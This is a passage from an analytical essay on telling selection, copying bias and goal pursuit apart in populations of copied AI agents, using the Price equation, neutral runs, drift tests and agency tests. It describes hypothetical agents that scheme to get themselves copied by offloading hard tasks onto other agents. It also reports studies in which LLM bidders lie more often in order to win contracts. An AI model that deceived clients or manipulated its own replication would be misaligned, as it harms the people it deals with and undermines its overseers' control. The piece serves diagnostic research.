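| B | 5 | 5 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 3.4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 | 3.4 |

Nettle (2020) produced the same result on a larger scale in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* by simulating people who learn songs. Each generation had 1,000 singers, each learning from five singers in the previous generation, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable the songs were over 20 generations. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who on average reproduced what they had heard. In another, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the last, elaborate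 songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them enough to more than cancel that advantage. Songs became simpler in all three simulations, and the curves of unpredictability over time look almost identical.

Nettle explains that biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to usefulness, so the within-lineage term is normally close to zero. Human learning, however, can produce a trend without selection. In one type of experiment, a person hears a story and retells it, the next person hears only the retelling, and so on. Every version has exactly one descendant, which rules out selection, yet experiments of this type have produced regular grammar and common musical rhythms quite quickly.

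A prompt that a language model rewrites each time it is copied is probably more like a retold story than like DNA. A steady trend in a pool of AI components is therefore poor evidence of selection until someone has measured the change within lineages.

### Luck and ambition in the selection term

The selection term is positive whenever agents with larger requests leave more copies, even if the reason is luck. If the parent of each of the ten copies were drawn at random from the pool, the 4-hour agents would be the parents of seven or more copies about 17% of the time. In those cases, the selection term would be at least 0.4 from drift alone. A neutral run shows how large a selection term chance can produce. In such a run, the company still rewrites and replaces agents but chooses at random which ones to keep.

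A hitchhiking trait, such as British spelling in the 4-hour prompts, will have a positive selection term too. Frank describes a refinement in which the analyst regresses fitness on both traits at once to estimate how much each contributes while the other stays fixed. This works only if some prompts have one trait without the other.

The selection term also includes the results of an agent's own efforts to leave copies. Suppose two of the 4-hour agents work out from their notes that the company copies its most productive agents. They pass their hard tasks to two of the 2-hour agents so they can finish more tasks themselves. At the end of the month, the two agents that passed on their hard tasks leave two copies each, the two that received them leave none, and the other six leave one each. The 4-hour agents again leave seven copies and the 2-hour agents three, all exact.

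The selection term is 0.4 and the within-lineage term is zero, as in case A. But if the schemers had believed the company chose at random, they would have kept their hard tasks. If all ten agents had then left one copy each, the average would have stayed at 3. The entire rise depends on two agents pursuing a goal, and larger requests are only a by-product.

A large selection term shows that the trait spread through differences in copying. Some agents may have caused those differences on purpose, so a large term is not evidence that the agents are harmless.

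### Selection one level down

Change within a lineage can result from selection among smaller components. Suppose each of the ten agents has ten notes, five advising it to ask for 2 hours and five advising 4. Each agent follows a random note for each task, so it asks for 3 hours on average. During the month, a clean-up program replaces each agent's notes with seven copies of the 4-hour notes and three of the 2-hour notes. Each agent now asks for 3.4 hours on average. At the end of the month, every agent leaves one copy, which inherits its notes.

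The correct split depends on which unit is recorded. For agents, all of the change is within lineages, as in case B, while for the notes inside any one agent, all of it is due to selection, as in case A.

Biologists know this effect well. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) gives the example of certain yeasts in which shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones. The short genomes can become more common inside a cell even though they reduce the cell's fitness. In a record of cells, this increase appears as a difference between parent and offspring.

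The remedy is to apply the equation twice. An agent's d is the change in the average advice of its notes, so an investigator with a record of the notes can split d into selection among notes and change within notes. The same procedure works for components inside the notes and at each level below them.

The number of rounds at each level also affects the split. If the clean-up program runs every week and favours 4-hour notes at the same rate each time, those notes will make up 97% of an agent's notes after four weeks, and the agent's average request will have reached 3.9 hours before the company's monthly round begins. Frank makes the general point that the more rounds of selection happen within groups for each round between groups, the more the change within groups dominates.

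Comparing January's pool directly with June's causes a similar problem. If an agent's descendants come to differ from one another and some then multiply more than others, the comparison counts this selection as change within the original agent's lineage. Calculating the two terms for every month and adding up each term separately avoids this.

### Mistakes, learning and design in the within-lineage term

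In case B every copy asks for 0.4 hours more than its parent. This could have several causes. The rewriting program may have a copying bias. The agents may have learned from failed tasks and recorded the lesson in their notes. Or each agent may have revised its successor's prompt, expecting the successor to benefit from a larger request. The within-lineage term is 0.4 whichever explanation is right, although the rewriting program has no goal and an agent that revises its successor's prompt clearly does.

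Nettle's within-lineage term for human culture is just as mixed, since it covers memory lapses, limited attention and deliberate strategies. Frank says the term contains everything the selection term leaves out, including the effects of lightning strikes and new sources of food. For the company, a comparable event might be a new version of the language model that makes every agent ask for more.

The company could separate some of these causes by recording each agent's request at the start of the month, just before copying, and just after. A change during the month could come from learning or a new model, but not from the rewriting program. A jump at copying points to the rewriting program or deliberate redesign, but these measurements can't distinguish between the two.

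In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, any gain in a child's score over its parent's would count toward the within-lineage term, whether the parent designed the gain or it happened by accident.

### How economists split an industry's growth

Economists face the same problem when an industry becomes more productive. Existing firms may have improved, or better firms may have displaced worse ones. In Alchian's example, where no businessman adjusts his labour force, the whole change in the industry's average comes from some firms shrinking or closing while others grow.

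In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) applied a split of this kind to American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and materials combined. It grew by about 10% in the average industry. A plant's share of its industry's output corresponds to an agent's share of the pool in the Price equation. Their formula separates four effects, and they calculated it in two ways, weighting changes in each plant's productivity either by its initial share or by the average of its initial and final shares.

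| Source of growth | Counterpart in the company's pool | Weighted by starting shares | Weighted by average shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within plants: plants become more productive | Lineages raise their requests | 48% | 65% |
| Between plants: plants that were already productive gain share | Lineages with large requests multiply | −8% | 10% |
| Cross effect: plants that improve also gain share | Lineages that raise their requests also multiply | 34% | no separate figure |
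| Entry and exit | New agents arrive from outside and some lineages die out | 26% | 25% |

The two columns differ mostly because they assign the cross effect differently. Using average shares divides it about equally between the within-plant and between-plant effects. The Price equation puts all of it in the within-lineage term, because it weights each change by the number of copies. Frank also describes a version, which the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers, that moves the cross effect into the selection term. Among plants that operated throughout the decade, selection accounts for either −8% or +26% of the growth, depending on the version. An investigator whose conclusion depends on the sign of the selection term should report the cross effect separately.

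Foster and colleagues prefer starting shares in principle because the separate effects are easier to interpret, but they warn that this method is more sensitive to data errors. If a census overstates a plant's output in 1987, the plant will seem to have gained both productivity and share, which inflates the cross effect.

The result also depends on how a plant's size is measured. With starting shares, the within-plant effect is 45% of growth in output per hour of labour if size is measured by output, and 77% if it is measured by hours of labour. Plants can become more productive while employing fewer people, as many steel mills did in this period, so a plant may gain share of output while losing share of labour. Similarly, a model on Hugging Face can have many downloads but few child models.

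The basic Price equation handles exit more easily than entry. A component that exits has a fitness of zero, so its loss belongs to the selection term. A new plant has no parent, and Frank reports that Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation with a separate term for such newcomers. Suppose the company's ten agents leave eight copies that still average 3 hours, and an engineer adds two hand-written agents that ask for 5 hours. The average rises to 3.4 hours. The newcomers' term accounts for the whole 0.4-hour rise, because the newcomers make up a fifth of the pool and ask for 2 hours more than the old average.

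Such results vary widely in later work. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found that learning within firms outweighs market selection in French, German, British and American manufacturing. The split alone does not show that firms learned, since a firm can also raise its productivity by closing its worst department. Foster and colleagues found that entry and exit contributed a larger share of American growth in downturns. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to Chile and Korea and found a larger share in periods of fast growth. *The significance of structural transformation in productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) uses the Price equation itself to correct a possible source of bias in the economists' method.

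### Where the change is, and why it happened

The split locates a change but does not identify its cause. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the Price equation has the same algebraic form as several methods from other fields. Demographers, for instance, divide the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to the ages of their populations and a part due to the death rates at each age. Frank argues that such a division is only a description until the analyst adds a what-if comparison and specifies what stays fixed. For the company, one such comparison would require knowing how many copies the 4-hour agents would have left if they had asked for 2 hours and nothing else had changed, which the lineage record does not show.

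Some critics regard the equation as empty because it is true of any population. Frank reports that they compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, but argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal things about it. This seems right for diagnosis, within limits. The two terms always add up to the actual change, so they account for all of the rise, but their adding up is not evidence for any explanation of it.

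The equation does not predict the next month either. If the 4-hour agents in case A keep leaving 1.4 copies each and the 2-hour agents 0.6, the next rise will be 0.29 hours instead of 0.4, because there are fewer 2-hour agents left to displace. We can only calculate that figure by assuming that copying rates stay the same, and the first month's split does not show that they will.

An investigator needs to know which agents descended from which to calculate the split. Case A ends with seven agents asking for 4 hours and three asking for 2. The pool would look the same if every agent had left one copy and two of the 2-hour agents' copies had switched to 4, but the selection term would then be zero. Both histories have the same ten starting requests and the same ten final requests, so an investigator can distinguish them only with a record of parentage.

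If a component has two parents, the credit can be divided between them. But Nettle points out that ancestry stops being a useful concept when nearly everything influences everything else, or when two people revise each other's ideas in turn, because neither is then the ancestor. The same may be true of agents that keep editing one another's notes, in which case the selection term has no clear meaning.

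The investigator also needs actual copy counts and can't substitute finished tasks for them. *Price's equation made clear* states that "not every covariance admits a selection interpretation". If agents with large requests finish more tasks but the company copies agents for some other reason, the covariance between requests and finished tasks does not measure selection.

Finally, the record must include the trait in both parent and copy, and the trait must be one that copies can inherit. Suppose all ten agents have identical prompts, but five receive long tasks and ask for 4 hours on average, while the others receive short ones and ask for 2. If the five with long tasks leave seven of the next ten copies, the selection term is +0.4. The next month the copies receive an ordinary mix of tasks and all ask for 3 hours on average, so the within-lineage term is −0.4. The calculation shows selection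 for longer requests and a copying bias toward shorter ones, even though no prompt has changed and the average is still 3. The company can avoid this mistake by measuring every agent's request on the same set of test tasks.

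## Switch selection off and compare

A lineage record shows where a change occurred, but not what would have happened under a different retention rule. An investigator who can rerun the system can find out with a neutral run, which keeps components at random. A trend that continues in the neutral run does not depend on the retention rule.

To do this, the company makes a second copy of January's pool. The script manages the first copy in the usual way. In the second, it deletes and copies the same number of agents each month but chooses them at random. Both pools use the same language model, rewriting program and tasks. Suppose the average request rises from 10 hours to 14 in the first pool and from 10 to 13 in the second. Three of the four extra hours then came without selection, and only the remaining hour depends on which agents the company kept.

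One neutral run is not enough, since chance alone can move its average. If ten neutral runs all end between 12.5 and 13.5 hours, a result of 14 stands out. If they end anywhere between 9 and 16, that result could easily be due to chance.

The subtraction is also approximate, because the retention rule determines which prompts the program rewrites. A program that pulls every request towards 12 hours will raise an 8-hour prompt and lower a 16-hour one. Its effect in a pool under selection can therefore differ from its effect in the neutral run.

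Comparison with a neutral run also cannot separate copying bias from goal pursuit. Agents that ask for more hours to finish their tasks will do so in both pools, but agents that scheme to get copied will succeed only in the pool with selection. Anyone comparing the pools will therefore attribute the schemers' success to selection, even though those agents were pursuing a goal.

### Copying bias in language models

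When a language model does the rewriting, the investigator should expect some copying bias. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked it to change the program, then to change the new version, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid result. Each program had exactly one successor, so no program could leave more successors than another.

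They measured how much the programs varied in structure by reducing each one to a skeleton that leaves out details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. A conventional mutation program, which replaces random parts of the code, produced about 143 different skeletons per chain.

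The strength of the bias depended on details an engineer might think unimportant, such as the wording of the instruction. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the model was asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when it was asked for "exploratory modifications". The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225, although Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

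A neutral run therefore has to use the same model and rewriting instruction as the system being studied. The size of the effect in ordinary prompts is uncertain, because all of these chains used one small programming language.

### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a neutral run in an experiment on selection among AI agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

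Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents with a negative balance left the population. To fill each vacancy, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation".

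The neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. The program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts had any information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy. An agent could still try to answer correctly, but it could not adjust its behaviour to earn money or survive, so those two aims cannot explain why the populations diverged.

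Most of the early agents lost money under the payment rules. In the token market, the average agent initially wrote 309 tokens per question, enough to lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. In the accuracy market, an agent had to answer 80% of questions correctly to break even, and the average agent initially answered 37% correctly.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
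|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% (p = 0.016) | 37% to 10% (p = 0.020) | 38% to 67% (p = 0.117) |
| Tokens per question, first to last round | 312 to 443 (p = 0.016) | 309 to 160 (p = 0.016) | 310 to 383 (p = 0.129) |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |

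Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the first and last rounds differed only by chance. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the p-values upwards because they made twelve comparisons. The changes in the neutral condition are not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also compared the final rounds. Accuracy was higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041) and lower in the token market (p = 0.005). Token use was lower in the token market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.002). It was higher in the accuracy market, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.212). They therefore attribute the first three differences to selection and leave open whether selection caused the fourth.

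The prompts are easy to read. Late in the accuracy market, they contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory".

### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and by 29 in the neutral condition, so rewriting may account for about half of the gain. The neutral rise could be chance, but ten runs are too few to dismiss an increase of that size. It also has a plausible cause, since a language model rewriting a prompt for an arithmetic service probably tends to add advice about working carefully.

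In the token market, the same bias would have worked against selection. Accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the neutral populations. If rewriting was raising accuracy, selection had to offset that increase before it could lower accuracy.

The estimate of one half is rough because the accuracy market replaced about 19 agents per run, while the neutral condition replaced 48. Rewriting therefore probably contributed less in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition. A closer control would pair each market run with a neutral run that, in each round, removes as many random agents as went bankrupt in the market. The token market is easier to compare because its turnover almost matched the neutral condition's.

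Lineages can disappear even without selection. In the neutral condition, where no prompt had any advantage, about 13 of the 20 founding lineages disappeared. In eight of the ten token market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. This is fairly strong evidence of selection, but part of the difference may come from choosing parents among only five agents, which would concentrate descent somewhat even if those five owed their profits to luck.

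A critic such as Boudry could also call the experiment breeding, because the experimenters decided which agents could become parents and no agent copied itself. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They also used only one model, and chose the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds partly based on a pilot.

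This is a good objection to any claim that this kind of selection is already under way in real markets. It matters less for diagnosis, because whether we call the rule a market or a breeding programme, the agents' behaviour changed greatly even though none of them knew what the rule rewarded.

### Why accuracy fell when errors cost nothing

Agents in the token market gained nothing by answering incorrectly, yet they ended up collecting payment for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Someone who saw only the final population might think they were cheating. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to a correlation between traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so prompts that save tokens also produce more errors.

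In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) distinguish direct selection, in which a trait itself affects fitness, from indirect selection, in which a trait changes because it is correlated with another trait that does. They estimate direct selection by regressing fitness on all the traits at once, as in the refinement that Frank describes.

For two traits measured in standard deviations, the arithmetic is short:

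selection on accuracy = direct selection on accuracy + correlation × direct selection on token use

Among agents in the token market, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.81. If selection lowers token use by one standard deviation without acting directly on accuracy, accuracy will fall by 0.81 standard deviations. The loss carries over to the next round as long as the copied prompts still discourage written working.

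CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* uses the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major as its example. During a drought in 1977, the birds ate the small seeds first, and most birds died. The survivors were larger in every measured trait. A regression indicated direct selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks but not for longer beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it is correlated with the other two traits.

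This differs somewhat from the hitchhiking of British spelling in the company's prompts. One rewrite can separate British spelling from the useful lines around it, but accuracy and token use are harder to separate because the model links them. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the markets did not create it.

Regression cannot show what caused the change, because an unmeasured trait may be responsible. Svensson (2023) writes in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that the method has started debates about causality that are still going on. For the finches, biologists had separate evidence that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds.

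An experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues did not run could supply similar evidence for the token market. The experiment would give every agent a calculator. Agents would no longer need to write out the steps, so accuracy would no longer depend on token use. Calls to the calculator would have to be free, or the market would select against using it. If the explanation is right, token use should still fall while accuracy stays high. If accuracy collapsed anyway, the investigator would have to look for another cause, such as prompts that discourage output so strongly that agents stop using the calculator. The new set-up would also need its own neutral run.

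### When agents revise themselves

A population can also change because each agent learns from its results. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated bidding contest with 50 scenarios. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile stating what it can offer. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. Both bidders have a reason to lie, because one charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500.

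The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the private profiles and counts the falsehoods. After a session, the bidding agent learns whether it won and reads the client's feedback. It then analyses its performance and rewrites its own instructions. These are the results for six models whose initial instructions did not mention deception:

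| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |

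The pattern was similar when the instructions allowed deception. The six models won between 0% and 12% of contracts before revising their instructions and between 24% and 56% afterwards. The share of turns with a false claim rose for all six.

Ying and colleagues call this process evolution, but it consists of a single revision by each agent. Nobody removes the losers or copies the winners, so in terms of the Price equation the whole change is within lineages. In their "Neutral" condition, the experimenters merely refrained from steering the agents towards honesty or deception, which does not make it a neutral run. They also describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which the experiment did not test. In game theory, the term means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common, and testing for that would require strategies to compete over many rounds.

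Goal pursuit is the more natural explanation. The agents are given the goal of winning and revise their instructions based on whether they won. In a smaller experiment in which the instructions allowed deception, Gemini's written reflections included an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns. But a sales pitch may become bolder each time a language model rewrites it, whatever the result of the last session. Ying and colleagues would have needed a comparison in which agents revised their instructions without seeing their results to rule this out.

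The figures are also weaker evidence that lying wins contracts than the paper's title suggests (it ends "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins"). Qwen's false claims per session barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.74, while its share of contracts rose from 8% to 44%, so something else in the revised pitches may have helped. The baseline figures, from single-pitch contests, are puzzling too, because the client is told to choose one of two bidders, yet no model won more than 12% of contracts as first bidder or 8% as second.

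### An experiment that mixed the causes

Selection, goal pursuit and copying bias could all have operated together in an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The game ran for ten generations.

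Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and declined slightly among GPT-4o agents. The retention rule could have produced the increase with Claude if generous agents ended up richer. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that did not survive, although Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak. The agents had also been told that their goal was to accumulate resources and that the best half would survive, so they may have worked out that cooperation would benefit them.

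Vallinder and Hughes themselves raise a third possibility, biased rewriting. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. To check for bias, they suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

A neutral run, in which the experimenters kept six agents at random, would also help here. The instructions tell new agents that they are reading advice from the best-performing half. To change only the retention rule, the experimenters would have to leave that sentence in, even though it would no longer be true, because removing it would also change what new agents are told about the advice.

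Chance in the first generation may also have mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation took off, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources. In the two runs where it did not, they gave 44% and 47%. With only five runs, this is weak evidence.

### Drift and the problem of relatives

Suppose one agent in a pool of 20 has a quirk in its prompt that has no effect on copying. Under drift alone, the quirk's expected share stays at one in 20, because its gains and losses average out to zero. If copies are exact and the pool stays the same size, the quirk will eventually be in every prompt or in none. Its expected share is still one in 20 at that point, so the probability that it ends up in every prompt must be 1/20. If 40 separate pools each began with one such agent, the quirk would spread to every agent in about two of them.

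Without selection, one founder's lineage will still eventually take over any such pool, and each of the 20 has the same 1/20 chance. A takeover is therefore evidence of selection only if it happens faster than it could by drift alone, or if the same trait wins in more pools than expected by chance.

Drift is stronger in small populations. If every component in a new round is a copy of a random parent, a trait at 50% will typically move by about 11 percentage points in one round among 20 components, by 5 points among 100, and by 1.6 among 1,000. Drift depends on how many components leave copies, so a company that copies only three of its 100 agents will see far more drift than if any of the 100 could be copied.

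Common descent also reduces the number of independent observations. If 15 of 20 agents share a phrase because they inherited it from one ancestor, the phrase arose once, and an analyst who counts 15 independent cases will be much too confident. The ten token-market runs ended with 200 agents descended from only about 13 founders. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore used one average per run in their tests, giving ten observations per condition.

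### Records without an experiment

Nobody can rerun the history of Hugging Face with selection switched off. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) introduces a test for records of such histories, the frequency increment test. It checks whether a trait's share of a population has moved in one direction more consistently than drift would explain.

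Drift moves a share further when the trait is near 50% than when it is rare or nearly universal, and further over a long interval than a short one. The test therefore rescales each change:

Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time between measurements)

Under drift, the values of Y average zero and have roughly a normal distribution. The analyst then applies an ordinary t-test, which compares the average of Y with its scatter:

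t = average of Y / (standard deviation of Y / √number of changes)

In one pool of the company's agents, for example, the share that ask for at least 12 hours is 30%, 36%, 41%, 49%, 54% and 62% in six monthly measurements. The five values of Y are all close to 0.09, so t is 9.9 and the p-value is about 0.0006. In another pool, the share goes from 30% to 48%, 38%, 56%, 47% and 62%. The total rise is the same, but t is 1.0 and the p-value is 0.37. The test estimates the strength of drift from the fluctuations in the share, and in the second pool these are large enough for drift to explain the rise.

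Feder and colleagues designed the test for populations of unknown size. The company knows how many agents it copies, so it could simulate random copying instead of inferring the strength of drift. Outsiders who study public models usually lack this information.

The test needs at least three measurements, because two give only a single change, which can't show how much the changes vary. It tends to miss weak selection, which noise hides, and very strong selection, which may be over before the second measurement. It also performs poorly when each measurement covers few individuals. Feder and colleagues applied it to samples of ten or fewer from a virus that earlier researchers had grown at rising temperatures. It detected selection on only one of the mutations, although most of them were probably beneficial.

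The test makes further assumptions that are doubtful for AI components. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, points out that it is unbiased only if population size is constant and the measurements contain no sampling noise. Nishino's version allows for changing size by using other, independent traits as a reference. The original test also assumes that the trait is independent of all others. But traits in the same prompt are not independent when a company copies whole prompts.

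The choice of time intervals can change the result as well. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, re-examined a study that had applied the test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". Under most ways of dividing 200 years of text into periods, the test rejected drift for three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. It rejected drift for "sneak" under almost every division into periods of varying length, but under none into periods of equal length. An investigator should therefore choose how to divide the data before looking at the results, or report results for several divisions.

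As Karjus and colleagues note, rejecting drift shows only that some non-neutral process may be at work. The steady rise from 30% to 62% (p = 0.0006) could come from selection, from biased rewriting, or from agents that raise their own requests because they expect to finish more tasks.

A high p-value does not rule out goal pursuit either. Agents that raise their requests for long tasks and lower them for short ones would produce a jagged series if the company's mix of tasks varied from month to month. The test could then fail to reject drift even though the agents made every change on purpose.

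## Change what pays and see which part adapts

Changing what large requests achieve can separate goal pursuit from copying bias, which a neutral run cannot do. Agents that pursue a goal should respond to the change, while a biased rewriting program will carry on as before.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a formal test on this idea. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it will not adapt if somebody widens the pipe.

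### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it heads left, the chance is 0.3.

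The experimenters now swap the odds, so the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will head left.

The test distinguishes ordinary variables from mechanism variables. Ordinary variables describe which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes in every trial. The mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice of direction, the slip probability is the mechanism for its position, and the odds on the cheese's location are the mechanism for its reward.

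To test for agency, the experimenters have to change a mechanism and let the mouse learn about the change, for instance over many trials. If they move the cheese only once, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse has no chance to adapt.

For an agent in the company's pool, the ordinary variables might be the hours it requests for a task, the hours it receives and whether it finishes. The mechanisms are then the agent's rule for making requests, the data centre's rule for granting them, and how the hours received affect the chance of finishing.

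### How the method finds decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for working out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are goals. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Vary one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and record whether the remaining one responds. The mouse's policy responds both to the odds on the cheese and to the slip probability. (If the mouse slipped more often than not, it would do better to head away from the cheese.)
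2. Check whether each response survives when the variable concerned no longer affects anything else. If the mouse's position had no effect on its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the slip probability. Its position is therefore only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the response to the cheese's odds survives.
3. Check whether the response disappears when the choice itself has no effects. If heading left or right made no difference to where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the odds. A response that continued anyway would need some other explanation.
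4. Label the variables. A choice whose policy shows a response that passes both checks is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a goal. Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy and can respond to each change. Real agents often miss changes, and an agent that wants to finish its tasks but has not noticed that large requests stopped helping will look like the rock.

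The labels also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model omits the true goal, the procedure labels that goal's immediate causes as goals instead. An investigator who recorded the computing hours that agents receive, but not whether they finish their tasks, could conclude that the agents want computing power for its own sake.

Shared goals cause a different error. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a human and a robot have the same goal, and the paper's procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. The procedure could make the same mistake with 100 agents that all care about how many tasks the company finishes, even if nothing coordinates them.

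### When the process that made a system counts as part of it

The definition is hard to apply to simple systems. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, where the creation process is the training, design or selection that produced the system. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. The trained policy usually stays the same if its actions start having different effects, but retraining would produce a different policy, so the training process meets the definition.

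A population under selection meets the definition of an agent in the same way. If large requests began to delay tasks, the company's pool would adapt through deletion and copying even if none of its members did, so the pool and its retention rule together count as an agent under it. The definition would also include Alchian's Chicago traffic.

This has already happened in experiments with language models. In the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, whole populations adapted to the payment rule although no agent had feedback or memory. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market in which each language-model agent bids a fixed amount for the right to act. Agents that bid more than they can expect to earn eventually run out of money and leave the market, while useful agents with lower bids can build up wealth. Bids across the market therefore move towards the value of the work, as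 if the agents had estimated it.

So a test for agents can be positive in exactly the case an investigator wants to distinguish from goal pursuit. Kenton and colleagues accept that it may seem inconvenient to have to consider how a system was created, but they regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The test is still useful for diagnosis because an investigator can apply it to the thermostat alone, then to the thermostat with its designers, and compare the results. This comparison matters more than a single verdict of "agent". If only the combination passes, the designers are doing the adapting. Similarly, if the pool adapts only when the company replaces agents, the adaptation comes from replacement.

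The comparison requires a clear boundary. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese before each move can be described as following a fixed rule, "go to where the cheese is", or as changing its rule whenever the cheese moves. The mouse does the same thing under both descriptions, but the procedure finds an agent only under the second. The company can limit this problem by writing down in advance what belongs to an agent (such as its model, prompt and notes) and which changes will count as adaptation.

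### Three arms

To find out which part of its pool adapts, the company could make three copies of the July pool, in which 20 agents ask for 10 hours per task, 60 ask for 14 and 20 ask for 18. The average is 14. It then changes what pays: requests above 10 hours now go into a queue, where tasks often miss their deadlines, so agents with small requests finish more tasks. Each copy of the pool runs for three months under different conditions:

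- **Frozen arm:** agents keep the same model, prompt and notes, and the company clears everything else from their memory after each task. It deletes and copies no agents.
- **Learning arm:** agents see their results and can update their notes, but the company still deletes and copies none.
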